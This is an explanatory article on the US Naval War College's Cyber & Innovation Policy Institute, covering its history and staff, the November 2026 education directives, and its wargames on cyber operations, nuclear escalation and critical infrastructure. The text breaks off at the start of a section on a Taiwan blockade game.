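# The Cyber &amp; Innovation Policy Institute at the US Naval War College

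## What is the Cyber &amp; Innovation Policy Institute, and who works there?

The Adm. James R. Hogg Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute (CIPI) is a small research centre at the U.S. Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Its scholars study how computer networks and other new technologies change war, often by running games in which officers, officials and business executives play out an invented crisis. The college created the institute in 2018 from an older centre that studied cyber conflict.

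The Naval War College is a graduate school for military officers and civilian officials. Rear Adm. Stephen Luce founded it in 1884 as a place for original research on war. The first class, in 1885, had nine students, and more than 50,000 have graduated since.

The college owes much of its reputation to wargames, exercises in which people make decisions in an invented crisis or war. Players take roles, read a scenario and choose what to do. Umpires or a set of rules then determine the outcome, which the players face in the next round. Teachers use games to train judgement, and researchers use them to study how people decide. For about two decades between the world wars, the college gamed a war with Japan. Rubel (2026), a former director of wargaming at the college, credits those games in *The Hegseth Grenade* with revealing that the fleet would have to cross the Pacific in stages, by way of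 the islands Japan then governed, to stay supplied. Rubel also repeats Admiral Chester Nimitz's remark that nothing in the Pacific war came as a surprise except the kamikazes.

Two more terms recur in the institute's work. A cyber operation is an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary's systems, such as copying a ministry's email or shutting down a power station's controls. Escalation is a rise in the violence or the stakes of a crisis. It is deliberate when, for example, a government bombs an airfield to make its opponent back down. It is inadvertent when a government intends an act but not the reaction it provokes, as when it breaks into a radar network merely to look around and the opponent mistakes the intrusion for the start of an attack and opens fire. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act at all, as when a crew fires a missile by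 mistake.

### From study centre to institute

The college set up its Center for Cyber Conflict Studies in 2011, with Chris Demchak as founding director. On 29 August 2018, the U.S. Naval War College announced that a new institute would replace the centre. Rear Adm. Jeffrey Harley, then the college's president, said he wanted to honour Adm. James Hogg and recognise how important cyber had become to the Navy. From 1995 until he retired in 2013, Hogg had directed the Strategic Studies Group, a Newport team that developed new ideas for the Chief of Naval Operations. Hogg said that more than 80 members of the group had worked on cyberspace over two full years.

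The new institute was largely the old centre with a higher status. Demchak kept her chair, the Rear Adm. Grace Murray Hopper professorship of cyber security, and became the institute's senior cyber scholar. Peter Dombrowski served as interim director while the college looked for a permanent one. He had chaired the college's Strategic Research Department and written a series of articles on cyber conflict with Demchak. The core faculty in 2018 were Demchak, Nina Kollars and Jacquelyn Schneider, and the college expected experts from its other departments to take part.

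The institute's membership is hard to define because most of the college's centres shared members. In PBN's *Five Questions With* (2019), an interview with a Rhode Island business newspaper, Dombrowski called building the institute "herding cats". The college had several hundred faculty and professional staff, at least 20 of whom had an interest in cyberspace and innovation. Michael Schmitt, the founding director of the college's Stockton Center for International Law and an authority on the law of cyber operations, was also an active member of the institute. A publication by someone affiliated with the institute may therefore owe a good deal to another part of the college.

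Frank L. Smith III now directs the institute. He held the post by May 2025, and the U.S. Naval War College still named him as director in its account of a workshop in May 2026. Kollars and Jay Vogt, a professor, were then designing games for the institute. Demchak and Mike Poznansky, an associate professor, were on the faculty in February 2026.

Schneider is the only one of the original three who left. NSI's *Jackie Schneider Bio* (2018), dated May, lists her as an assistant professor at the college and a core member of the old centre. By February 2022, according to USCC's *Jacquelyn Schneider Bio* (2022), she was a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, and kept only a nonresident fellowship in Newport. She must have moved between the end of August 2018 and February 2022, but the biographies don't give a more exact date. At the Hoover Institution she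 directs a programme of wargames and crisis simulations. The date matters mainly for credit, because her work at Stanford is Hoover's even where it continues research she began at the college.

### Research, teaching and workshops

The institute is part of the Strategic and Operational Research Department, which belongs to the Center for Naval Warfare Studies, on the research side of the college. Rubel writes in his history of the college that research drifted away from the teaching curriculum after 1945, and that the college set up separate research bodies to answer requests from the Navy's staff and its fleets. The institute is one of the later of these bodies, though its faculty also teach.

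The U.S. Naval War College's web page for the institute, *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute*, divides the institute's research into three lines: cyber wargaming, cybersecurity organisations and practices, and innovation and future warfare. An older version of the page, *About the Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute*, explains the reasoning behind each line in more detail.

The case for studying wargames themselves starts with the difficulty of judging a cyberattack's effects in a game. An umpire can estimate the damage from a missile strike using the range and the warhead, but has much less to go on when a player orders a cyberattack on a port, because the result depends on secret access and on the particular software in use. The institute's scholars believe that commanders and analysts have the same trouble in real life when they try to interpret a cyber operation, combine it with other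 operations and judge afterwards what it achieved.

The research on organisations is largely historical. Civilian emergency response teams and informal groups of well-meaning hackers have worked on network security since the 1980s, and the US military's cyber forces have a record of more than a decade. The institute's scholars compare these communities to learn what works. Research on innovation covers artificial intelligence, quantum computers, autonomous weapons and fleets that mix crewed and uncrewed ships. In May 2026 the college reworded its list of research areas, giving the defence of critical infrastructure a separate entry and combining wargaming with organisations.

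Reports on single games are the most distinctive part of the institute's published output. The July 2017 game was about when a cyberattack on private companies becomes a national security incident, and when and in what role the Defense Department should step in. The July 2019 game was the third in a series on critical infrastructure that began in 2016, before the institute existed. Dombrowski expected 50 executives from finance and energy to join government officials and work through what the Trump administration's new cyber strategy would require of them. A later report covers a digital blockade of Taiwan. The output also includes a primer on cyberspace for the Defense Department (January 2021), the book *Cyber Wargaming*, and the articles and books that faculty publish under their own names. Institute staff also took part in the International Crisis Wargame, a repeated experiment on cyber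 operations and nuclear decisions.

Students take part in the research through the Gravely Group, one of the college's advanced research programmes, named after Vice Adm. Samuel L. Gravely Jr. Its members are officers and officials studying at the college. They research cyber operations and information under faculty direction, and some help design games. Faculty also teach two electives, Cyber Security and Military Innovation, and help with the core curriculum.

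Since 2022, the students, faculty and invited outsiders have met at a summer workshop each year. The fourth, "CYBERCOM.Next?", ran from 28 to 30 May 2025 and dealt with the future of U.S. Cyber Command, the military command responsible for cyber operations. Participants discussed how the armed forces should recruit, train and use their cyber specialists. According to the U.S. Naval War College (2025), they tested their proposals against a scenario by playing them as moves in an analytical wargame.

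Several of the participants then wrote for a December 2025 special issue of *The Cyber Defense Review*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Smith, Demchak and Poznansky were its guest editors. The issue also took open submissions, and the editors had to decide whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Partners with The Army Cyber Institute*. Conferences are often turned into publications this way, but it means that the people who ran the workshop also judged some of the papers that came out of it.

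The fifth workshop, "Cyber Seabed to Space", met from 27 to 29 May 2026 and covered communications in a Pacific war, from fibre-optic cables on the ocean floor to satellites in low orbit. Participants played the Digital Straits Wargame, which Vogt, Kollars and Gravely students had designed. Smith said, "Modern warfare depends on infrastructure that wasn't built for war." Companies own the cables and many of the satellites that the armed forces rely on.

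### Independence inside the Navy

The institute offers "independent analysis" to senior leaders, but it is part of the Navy, which is also one of its main customers, so its work cannot be independent in the way a university's would be. Its scholars are allowed to publish views that are not official. For example, *Ten Years In*, Schneider, Goldman and Warner's collection on the first decade of American cyber strategy, carries the usual notice that the views are the authors' own. This lets scholars disagree with policy while allowing the Navy to disown their views. However, the collection is part of the college's Newport Papers series, which consists of projects that the college's leaders consider of particular interest, so they have some say in what the series includes.

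There is at least a little evidence that the freedom is real. On its older web page, the institute called commentary on great power competition "currently in vogue" and doubted how much it meant beyond questionable assumptions about high-end warfare. Competition with China and Russia had been the official theme of American defence strategy since 2018, and few government offices would publish even mild dissent from it on their websites.

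Secrecy is a larger obstacle for outside readers. The institute does both open and classified research. When PBN asked Dombrowski whether its work had affected military policy, he said yes, "although we cannot talk in public about our most significant contributions", and mentioned wargames and tailored analysis for the Navy and other parts of government. He may well be right about their importance, but outsiders cannot check and can judge the institute only by its open work.

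Some of the money is private. The Naval War College Foundation's *Help address the critical cyber issues of today!* asks the public for tax-deductible gifts towards the college's cyber work and presents the institute as the centre of that work. The foundation also supports the summer workshops. Individual scholars can win outside grants too. Schneider's 2022 biography lists one from the Stanton Foundation for wargames on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, and another from Minerva, a Pentagon programme for social science. Private support gives scholars some room to pursue questions the Navy has not asked, though their employer remains the same.

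### The directives of November 2026

The terms of that employment are now changing. On 9 November 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defence), told the college's students and faculty in Newport that military colleges had become "dangerously civilianized". Blake (2026) reports in *DOD Ends Partnership Between Brown, Naval War College* that in the speech Hegseth also attacked Brown University, whose partnership with the college began in 2014 and had ended in October. The speech followed a task force's review of the colleges. The War Department had said beforehand that the task force would look for deficient standards and check the colleges' alignment with the National Defense Strategy.

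A memorandum, *Reforming Professional Military Education to Forge Warfighters and Secure Victory*, accompanied the speech. Hegseth declared its 33 directives effective immediately, according to *Hegseth to cut civilians from military service colleges, wants focus on 'victory'* (Fletcher, 2026). But *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) gives deadlines of 90 to 270 days, with some changes to grading and assessment due in the academic year 2027–28.

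Three of the directives bear most directly on a research institute with civilian scholars:

- Colleges must assess students at the end of a course with standardised wargames or comprehensive examinations, and have 180 days to develop them.
- Newly hired civilian faculty will get no lifetime tenure and no emeritus status. Where appropriate, colleges will convert posts into renewable three-year contracts that depend on performance.
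- Most full-time faculty at the senior colleges should have direct military or defence experience.

Accounts differ on whether every college must run a wargame. Parry writes at one point of wargames "or" examinations, while Newsroom America's summary of the official release, *Hegseth Orders Sweeping Overhaul of Military Education to Refocus on Combat Lethality* (2026), lists wargames "and" examinations. According to the same summary, colleges will judge the new contract holders on their teaching and national security research.

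Rubel, an emeritus professor with more than twenty years on the Newport faculty, thinks the college needed the shock. He argues that its curriculum structure is over fifty years old and that only an order from above could have changed it. He had recommended similar changes himself, and the leadership had ignored him. He welcomes the return of wargaming to the centre of the curriculum, but he thinks Hegseth has the wrong use of it in mind. Rubel wants wargames used to explore problems, not to weed out officers under pressure. He also objects that some of the changes merely swap one presumed ideology for another. Pollock (2026), in *The military needs strategic thinkers, not just operators*, is more hostile, arguing that the reforms miss the purpose of military education, which is learning to deter conflict and to turn military power into lasting political advantage.

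None of these accounts mentions the institute, and no official statement has been found on how the directives will affect it, so the effects can only be inferred from the terms. The contract rule, as reported, applies to new hires, so it should affect the institute's future recruits but not its current civilian faculty. Credit for national security research should help those recruits, although three years is a short time to finish a book or repeat an experiment. The demand for wargames seems good for people who design them, but a graded game needs a standard scenario and an agreed idea of good play, while the institute's research games are useful largely because nobody knows beforehand what the players will do.

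## Do cyber weapons make leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons?

The institute's main evidence on nuclear war comes from a research game called the International Crisis Wargame. Its players act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour is trying to take a border region. Some cabinets learn that they can hack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and some learn that the neighbour can hack theirs. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared the decisions of 580 players and concluded that being able to hack an opponent's nuclear forces was more dangerous than being vulnerable to such an attack.

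The worry dates back at least to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally breaks into the American nuclear command system. The film prompted Ronald Reagan to order a review of the real system, which specialists call NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It includes the satellites, radars, command posts, radio links and cables through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold a launch. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation that devotes more than $77 billion to replacing the system's old analogue equipment with digital technology, which is more capable but gives hackers more to attack.

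A vulnerability is a way into one's own system, and an exploit is a way into the adversary's, so the same software flaw can be a vulnerability for one side and an exploit for the other. Counterforce attacks aim to destroy or disable an adversary's nuclear forces, whether by missile, commando raid or computer. Predelegation means authorizing lower commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons, so that they can act even if the capital cannot reach them.

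### Three rival predictions

Most scholars of the subject feared that vulnerable NC3 would make nuclear use more likely. A government that suspects hackers are in its NC3 may be tempted to fire its missiles before it loses the ability to launch them. Even if it holds back, it may put its forces on alert or give commanders advance authority to launch, and both steps make a launch by mistake more likely. Ashton Carter, later the secretary of defence, warned in 1987 that the superpowers could come to fear the weakness of their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first.

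Other scholars expected the same uncertainty to make leaders cautious. A government that doubts its own weapons has a good reason not to start a nuclear war. On this view it should also hesitate to hack an opponent's NC3, since it cannot be sure what the attack would do.

A third group thought misplaced certainty was the real danger. An exploit may stop working at any moment, because the system's owner can find the flaw or change the software. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had argued that this gives a government a reason to use the exploit while it still works, and to bring in aircraft, missiles or ships to take full advantage of it. The government would then launch an attack it would otherwise have thought too risky.

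The predictions differ on which teams would use nuclear weapons most often. If fear leads to war, it would be the teams with a vulnerability. If uncertainty restrains leaders, those teams would use them least often. If overconfidence is the problem, having an exploit would affect nuclear use more than having a vulnerability.

### How the game worked

The researchers randomly assigned players to teams of four to six and asked them to share out cabinet posts, such as head of state, minister of defence and intelligence adviser. Every team governed Our State, which had the same military strength as its rival, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using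 them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to receive a handout about an exploit, a handout about a vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with the exploit read that it had a high probability of success, was relatively covert, and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability read a similar description of an exploit that Other State could use against them. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups is probably an effect of the handouts.

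After discussing each scenario, a team wrote a response plan in which it described its strategy, chose from a list of sixteen actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and ranked its objectives. The players then filled in individual surveys about their reasons. Nobody played Other State, and no umpire decided whether a plan had worked. The second scenario began the same way regardless of what a team had done in the first, so the researchers could compare teams that had played years and continents apart. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) had already presented the game as an example of experimental wargaming.

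The first session was held in Bangkok in May 2018 with Indian and Pakistani experts who were there for unofficial talks. The college announced the institute three months later, and the institute adopted the project as its first wargame that November. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Cyber and Innovation Policy Institute holds 1st war game with unique twist*, the players in Newport included students from a local university and members of the Naval War College Foundation. Later sessions included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, graduate students at MIT and Tufts, and Silicon Valley technologists at Stanford. The last session was held online in May 2020. The institute shares credit for the project, since only 130 of the 580 players took part in Newport and Schneider was writing from Stanford by 2023.

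### What the players did

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. They were far more aggressive in the second, in which 85 per cent ordered air attacks and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert. But only 37 per cent invaded territory, and only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

All the teams that did so had an exploit. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives the size of each group, so the percentages can be turned back into approximate numbers of teams:

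| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% (11 of 27) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% (11 of 30) | 11% (3 of 26) |
| Vulnerability only | 28% (8 of 30) | 0% (0 of 23) |
| Neither | 28% (8 of 28) | 0% (0 of 24) |

The whole finding on nuclear use therefore depends on about eight teams, but it is unlikely to be luck. In the second scenario, 50 teams had an exploit and 47 did not. If the exploit had made no difference and the teams decided independently, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 is about 0.4 per cent.

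The smaller comparisons give much weaker evidence. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is a difference of two teams, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time. If one fewer exploit-only team had used nuclear weapons, that group's rate would have been 17 per cent. In the first scenario, about 22 of 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, against 16 of 58 without one, and chance would produce a gap of that size more than one time in five. The game gives fair evidence that an exploit made nuclear use more likely, but it cannot show that a vulnerability of one's own reduces that effect.

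The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Nine per cent of 97 teams is nine, one more than the groups' percentages imply. The paper counts twelve runs and 115 teams, but its list of sessions has thirteen dates and 117 teams. These discrepancies don't overturn the main result, since the paper states explicitly that no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, but with so few cases even one team matters.

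The most alarming part of the first prediction did not hold, as no team's plan linked nuclear use to fear about a vulnerability. Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent said the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use in the first scenario, and 48 per cent said so in the second. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real", and such doubts are a reason not to start a nuclear war.

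Some teams responded to those doubts in ways that may be nearly as dangerous. They planned to predelegate launch authority, or to automate retaliation with a "dead hand", a system that fires even if the leadership cannot give the order. One team told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked its NC3, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off, so in a real crisis a successful hack could have started a nuclear war. The team planned to announce this order as a deterrent.

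It is hard to say how common such plans were, because predelegation was not among the sixteen actions on the form and came up only when a team thought to write it in. The paper says that "many" teams turned to predelegation or automation and quotes several, but a few quotations cannot show how often teams did so or whether the frequency differed between conditions.

In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. In the first scenario, teams with both had used the exploit about half as often as the exploit-only teams because some feared being hacked in return, but this fear did not discourage them once the stakes rose. Many players thought hacking NC3 was less escalatory than bombing because it was covert. This reasoning is odd, since the hack would disarm a nuclear power in the middle of a war, and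 the victim might well take it for the first step of a nuclear attack.

Even more surprisingly, about 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, although the handout said they had no access to Other State's NC3. Nothing in the game had suggested that such an attack would work for them, so they must have already believed it before they played.

The authors also found counterforce in 43 of the written plans. Twenty of these relied on the cyber exploit, nineteen combined it with attacks by other means, and four used other means alone. The authors see this as support for Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that an exploit encourages wider attacks. The count fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because a team that had already decided to disarm Other State would naturally have used every tool it had.

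### Can a three-hour game tell us about nuclear war?

The researchers deliberately made the game's cyber weapon extreme. They admit that a real exploit could hardly shut down a country's whole nuclear force unless its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system was highly centralised and had very few backups. They chose such a powerful weapon because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour. If even a near-perfect weapon had no effect, they could conclude that weaker ones would have none either.

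This defence strengthens the finding on vulnerability, because teams that faced the worst possible hack and had no exploit of their own never used nuclear weapons. It doesn't support the finding on exploits, because the extreme weapon did have an effect and a weaker one might not. The exploit handout also promised a high probability of success, so players may have been confident simply because they trusted their briefing. The authors reply that the vulnerability handout used nearly identical language, yet players tended to downplay that threat, and some planned to repair a flaw they had no known way to repair. The authors had not expected this difference and want further tests with different handouts.

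However, the exploit handout described the weapon as a fact, while the vulnerability handout passed on an intelligence report of what Other State believed about its own weapon. A sensible cabinet might trust the first more, even without bias. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, because no briefing had encouraged them.

The lack of a live adversary is a more serious limit. No exploit failed, and no team saw its own NC3 stop working. Players knew they could be hacked but never had to decide what to do during an attack, when the pressure to launch should be greatest. Play was kept one-sided so that the game could be repeated under the same conditions. The paper points out that many plans contained "if-then" clauses about Other State's next move, and that some teams saved their exploit for later, so players did think beyond a single turn. But they never had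 to react to an actual reply, which is harder than imagining one.

The players also faced no real consequences. The authors answer that hours of discussion engage people more than a questionnaire does. When they gave the same scenario to survey respondents, 73 per cent answered questions about it correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent of the players in an online session. This shows that the players paid attention, but not that they were afraid. Some did take the nuclear taboo seriously. One reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use the arsenal.

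Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, which seems to have mattered. The Americans especially fixed on a port in Gray Region that the briefing hardly mentioned, because they struggled to see why anyone would fight for the region without it. Leaders who regard a lost province as sacred might play differently. Expertise seems to matter less. Schneider said in The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that cyber and nuclear specialists handled the crises much as other players did and differed mainly in the detail of their plans. The two countries in the game were also equally strong, which further limits the findings, since a weak nuclear state facing a strong one has much more reason to fear losing its weapons.

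Researchers use wargames to study this question because the alternatives are worse. No war between nuclear powers has been decided by a hacked command system, and governments keep their plans secret. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that deterrence is especially hard to observe because nothing happens when a threat works. Booth and Reddie also co-wrote the chapter on wargames as "synthetic data" in the institute's book, *Cyber Wargaming* (Smith, Kollars and Schechter, 2024). Researchers who cannot collect real cases create artificial ones and study how people make decisions in them. The book's editors maintain that the lessons from these games help explain how people deal with cyberspace in real life.

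The opening chapter describes a trilemma, which Voorhees explains well in The Cipher Brief's *Book Review*: a designer has to trade off analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. More detail may make a game more like a real crisis, but it can also make it harder to tell which detail caused which decision. The International Crisis Wargame is fairly simple, with invented countries and a single turn per scenario, which makes causes easier to trace but may make the game less realistic.

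The book also covers games that went wrong, including one on attacks against critical infrastructure in which small-group dynamics interfered with what the designers wanted to study. The same problem limits the crisis game, in which a forceful player could sway a whole cabinet. Its 580 players produced only about 115 team decisions in the first scenario and 97 in the second, and the results should be judged by those smaller numbers. In Air University Press's review of *Cyber Wargaming*, Maj. Paul Kearney praises the chapter on synthetic data but fairly complains that the rest of the book has little on what wargames can prove. The crisis game can show that people reason differently when they hold an exploit, and the surveys help to show why, but the 21 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often a real cabinet would launch.

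### Less bang than expected

*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022), which drew on the same series of games, is more reassuring. It examines what players used cyber operations for in general. The operations might replace other means, for example by shutting down a power station instead of bombing it, support an attack by blinding the enemy's radar, or add something new. The paper found that before a war players mainly used them alongside diplomacy, to shape the story that the world heard. Once war had escalated, players used them to support military operations. Cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence in either case.

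Schneider had noticed similar regularity in older games at the college, each with 150 to 200 officials and senior leaders. She wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us* that players used cyber operations in remarkably consistent ways between 2011 and 2016, even though the adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis changed. In her interview with The Record, she guessed that people react so calmly to a hack because someone first has to work out what failed and whether it was deliberate, and by then the initial anger has passed.

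The two papers are compatible. Cyber operations in general did little to increase violence, but a cyber weapon against the adversary's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) made some teams bolder. Many players wrongly assumed that hacking NC3 was safe, and a policymaker who read only the first paper could easily make the same mistake about hacking in general.

Recent wars fit the first paper fairly well. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Hamas began its cyberattacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel in October 2023, and that Israel seems to have waited nearly a week after its June 2025 strikes on Iran before launching a major cyberattack. Russia is a partial exception, since its cyberattacks on Ukraine came before the invasion and gave warning of it. But none of these wars was between nuclear equals. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during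 militarized crises?* says that no such crisis has yet involved cyber operations, and that academic research gives no reason to be confident that they would not escalate one.

### Why the shape of the network matters

Schneider (2026) has since built a theory around the admission that the game's exploit would work only against a highly centralised NC3. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article written at Stanford, she argues that scholars disagree about the danger because they have overlooked how nuclear networks are built.

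A network consists of nodes, such as radars or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them, such as the internet, can lose many nodes and still function. If everything passes through a few hubs, losing one or two can bring the network down. Governments still have reasons to prefer hubs, which are quicker and make it easier to keep control of the weapons. Schneider adds a second property, entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment.

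She combines the two properties to predict how a nuclear war might start. Deliberate escalation is most likely when a network has a few large hubs that serve only nuclear forces, because an attacker can be confident about what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. If conventional forces share those hubs, inadvertent escalation becomes the main risk, because an attacker trying to blind an army could also blind the nuclear warning system. If the network has many small, shared nodes, a single attack is unlikely to disable it, but the network is so complicated that accidents are the main concern. Many small nodes reserved for nuclear use are the safest arrangement, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

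Modern warning systems combine the two patterns. They have so many sensors that hacking one satellite achieves little, but the data flow into a small number of processing centres. Shutting down a centre would be difficult, and the outage would probably be brief, since the centre should have generators and other backups. Schneider thinks false data are more likely than a shutdown and more dangerous. If operators discover that some of their information is wrong, they may stop trusting any of it. If forces are on alert and junior commanders already have launch authority, that confusion could lead to an accidental launch. The predelegation that some teams chose as protection against hackers would therefore make this kind of hack more dangerous. But she also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

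She recommends duplicate nodes, varied equipment and manual procedures, which let a damaged system fail gradually. Keeping the hubs and defending them better is cheaper, but a government's ability to retaliate would then depend on defences it can't fully test. Schneider and her co-authors had already recommended resilient networks in 2023, because an attacker who doubts that an exploit will work is less likely to try it.

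The theory is plausible, but it is still a set of hypotheses. Schneider draws on network science and public descriptions of nuclear forces, and the detailed layouts needed to test her predictions are secret. The crisis game cannot settle the matter either, because every team with an exploit had the same, almost perfect one. A new version could vary how centralised the target was to test whether players became more cautious. The Hoover Institution has ended data collection for the original series but publishes the scenarios, handouts and surveys, so anyone with enough players could run one.

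## Can a society under attack keep its communications working?

Governments run their own nuclear networks, but companies own most of the cables, phone masts and power lines civilians rely on. When these fail, engineers, customers and volunteers with no official role do much of the repair work. Nina Kollars, an associate professor at the institute, studies what these people invent.

One of Kollars's cases is the gun truck. In 1967, when communist forces were ambushing American supply convoys in the highlands of Vietnam, drivers fitted cargo trucks with sandbags, steel plate and machine guns. She discussed the trucks in *Military Innovation's Dialectic* (2014), which predates the institute. She argues that useful military technology often comes from the people who have to use it, since they meet the problem first and soon find out whether a fix works. Their superiors matter more later, when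 someone must supply the steel, permit the change and pass the design to other units. Such inventions tend to get lost at that stage. The Army kept hardly any gun trucks after Vietnam, and in 2003 drivers in Iraq were again welding scrap metal to their vehicles.

Kollars sees independent hackers similarly. They look for flaws in products they didn't make and report them to the owner, ideally before a criminal finds them. According to her biography in Vogt and Kollars's *Cuts Both Ways* (2026), she co-founded the Maritime Hacking Village, a nonprofit that promotes ethical hacking of maritime equipment. Hackers depend on the organisations above them even more than soldiers do. A hacker can find a flaw in a ship's navigation system, but usually only the manufacturer or owner can repair it, and looking for it without permission may be a crime.

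### Two games on American infrastructure

The owners of power grids, banks and ports also have to decide when a cyberattack is too big for them to handle alone. The Center for Cyber Conflict Studies, the institute's forerunner, ran a game on that decision in July 2017. Its roughly 125 participants included staff from AT&T, Boeing, Campbell Soup and the New York fire department. *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) examines whether the damage, the target or the attacker makes a cyberattack a national security incident. Federal help depended on an attack reaching that level, but the definition of such an incident was largely open to interpretation.

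The designers prepared 66 attacks on 14 sectors of the economy, half for each of the two days. On the first day the attacker was a hostile state without nuclear weapons, and on the second it was an extremist group. The effects ranged from lost data to deaths and, in the nuclear sector, a release of radiation. Players wrote down what their company or agency would do and whom they would ask for help. They also filled in a survey at the end of each day.

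Companies mostly looked after themselves. Of the actions by companies and by state and local governments, 67 per cent were internal measures or public statements. Another 16 per cent were requests for emergency management, such as fire crews, and only 1 per cent were requests for retaliation. Just 11 per cent of the requests for support went to the Defense Department, and nobody asked the government to defend a company's network. When the players acting as the Justice Department and the FBI sent out a software patch against ransomware, the companies resisted because they doubted that officials understood their systems well enough.

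In the surveys, players chose energy more often than any other sector when asked where a national security incident had occurred. Deaths alone cannot explain this, because attacks on energy killed four people each day, while attacks on chemical plants killed six on the first day and four on the second. Players were more worried that a power failure would stop everything else. They reasoned similarly about transport. On the second day, attacks on that sector killed twelve people and the aviation authority grounded every flight. Players gave the grounding as their main reason for calling it a national security matter, so much of the disruption that made the attack seem serious came from the authorities' own precaution.

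The players seem to have found finance about as important as the average sector. It received 7 to 8 per cent in the survey, which the report treats as surprisingly little, since attacks closed the banks and the stock market on both days. But the report's chart shows shares of all responses, and respondents could choose several of the 14 sectors, so an average sector would get about 7 per cent.

The report also states that players responded to nuclear effects differently from any other kind, but only one of its three comparisons passes the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance. A second, which the report labels as passing, narrowly fails at 5.98 per cent. The attacker's identity made no significant difference to what players did, but its effect is hard to isolate because the designers also removed the gaming software on the second day, which led players to share less information.

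Schneider and colleagues recommended that the United States threaten retaliation for attacks on a short list of sectors: energy, transport, communications, water and nuclear power. They argued, "If everything matters, then adversaries may believe that nothing matters." Communications and water were not among the players' leading choices on either day. The researchers included them because so many other sectors depend on them, which is sensible but is their judgement rather than a survey finding.

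Players in 2017 also wanted the government to weaken hostile hackers before they could launch a large attack. A year later the Defense Department adopted a similar idea called "defend forward", which meant disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source. It then struggled to explain what this involved. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Defend Forward* (2019), the examples being discussed ranged from sharing intelligence with companies to unconfirmed reports of American malware in foreign power grids.

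The institute tested the policy in a wargame on 25 and 26 July 2019 with more than 100 people, about half of them senior figures from finance and energy. Schneider, who led the design, told ACC Docket in *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security* that the team was looking for "friction points" between companies and the government. The U.S. Naval War College (2019) hoped the findings would help the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to examine American cyber strategy.

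The business players ran eight invented companies in Blue State, four in each sector. Unlike the nuclear crisis game, this one had a live opponent, since other players governed a rival, Red State. The first move covered 180 days of ordinary competition. The second covered the 30 days before an election in Green State, an ally of Blue State, and the third covered the 30 days after it. The organisers added attacks by criminals and activists, so companies often couldn't tell who was behind an intrusion.

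While the companies repaired their networks, Blue State's government soon began hacking Red State's finance and energy systems, on the theory that a rival whose own infrastructure was vulnerable would hold back. Red State did restrain its attacks on Blue State's infrastructure at first and concentrated on influencing the election, but its campaign backfired and a candidate friendly to Blue State won. Limited attacks on Blue State's infrastructure followed, and tension also rose outside cyberspace. The report does not assess whether the strategy would work against a real adversary.

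The executives supported operations to weaken the attackers' ability to hack. They objected to threatening the other side's banks and power supply because they expected this to hurt consumer confidence and global markets and provoke worse attacks. They also had no clear way to ask the government for an operation or to argue against one. The report recommended that the government distinguish publicly between the two kinds of operation and give companies a better way to argue for or against proposed operations to weaken hostile hackers. It also advised officials to treat mainly domestic infrastructure differently from infrastructure with global ties.

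The report calls these findings "suggestive not definitive". It gives no percentages for the executives' views in its main findings, so readers cannot tell how widespread the objections were. The executives may be right about the risk, but they have an obvious reason to dislike a strategy that could bring retaliation on their own firms.

### The Taiwan Digital Blockade

The American companies in these games could count on a functioning country around them, but Taiwan might have to keep its networks running while China cut off supplies from outside. In May 2024, *Should Taiwan Attempt to Replicate the Zelensky Playbook?*, by Vogt, Kollars and Poznansky, considered the example of Ukraine's president, who kept talking to his people and the rest of the world after Russia invaded. Kollars and Vogt then built a game, described in *The Digital Blockade War Game*, to find out whether Taiwan's people,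 companies and government could show the same resilience.

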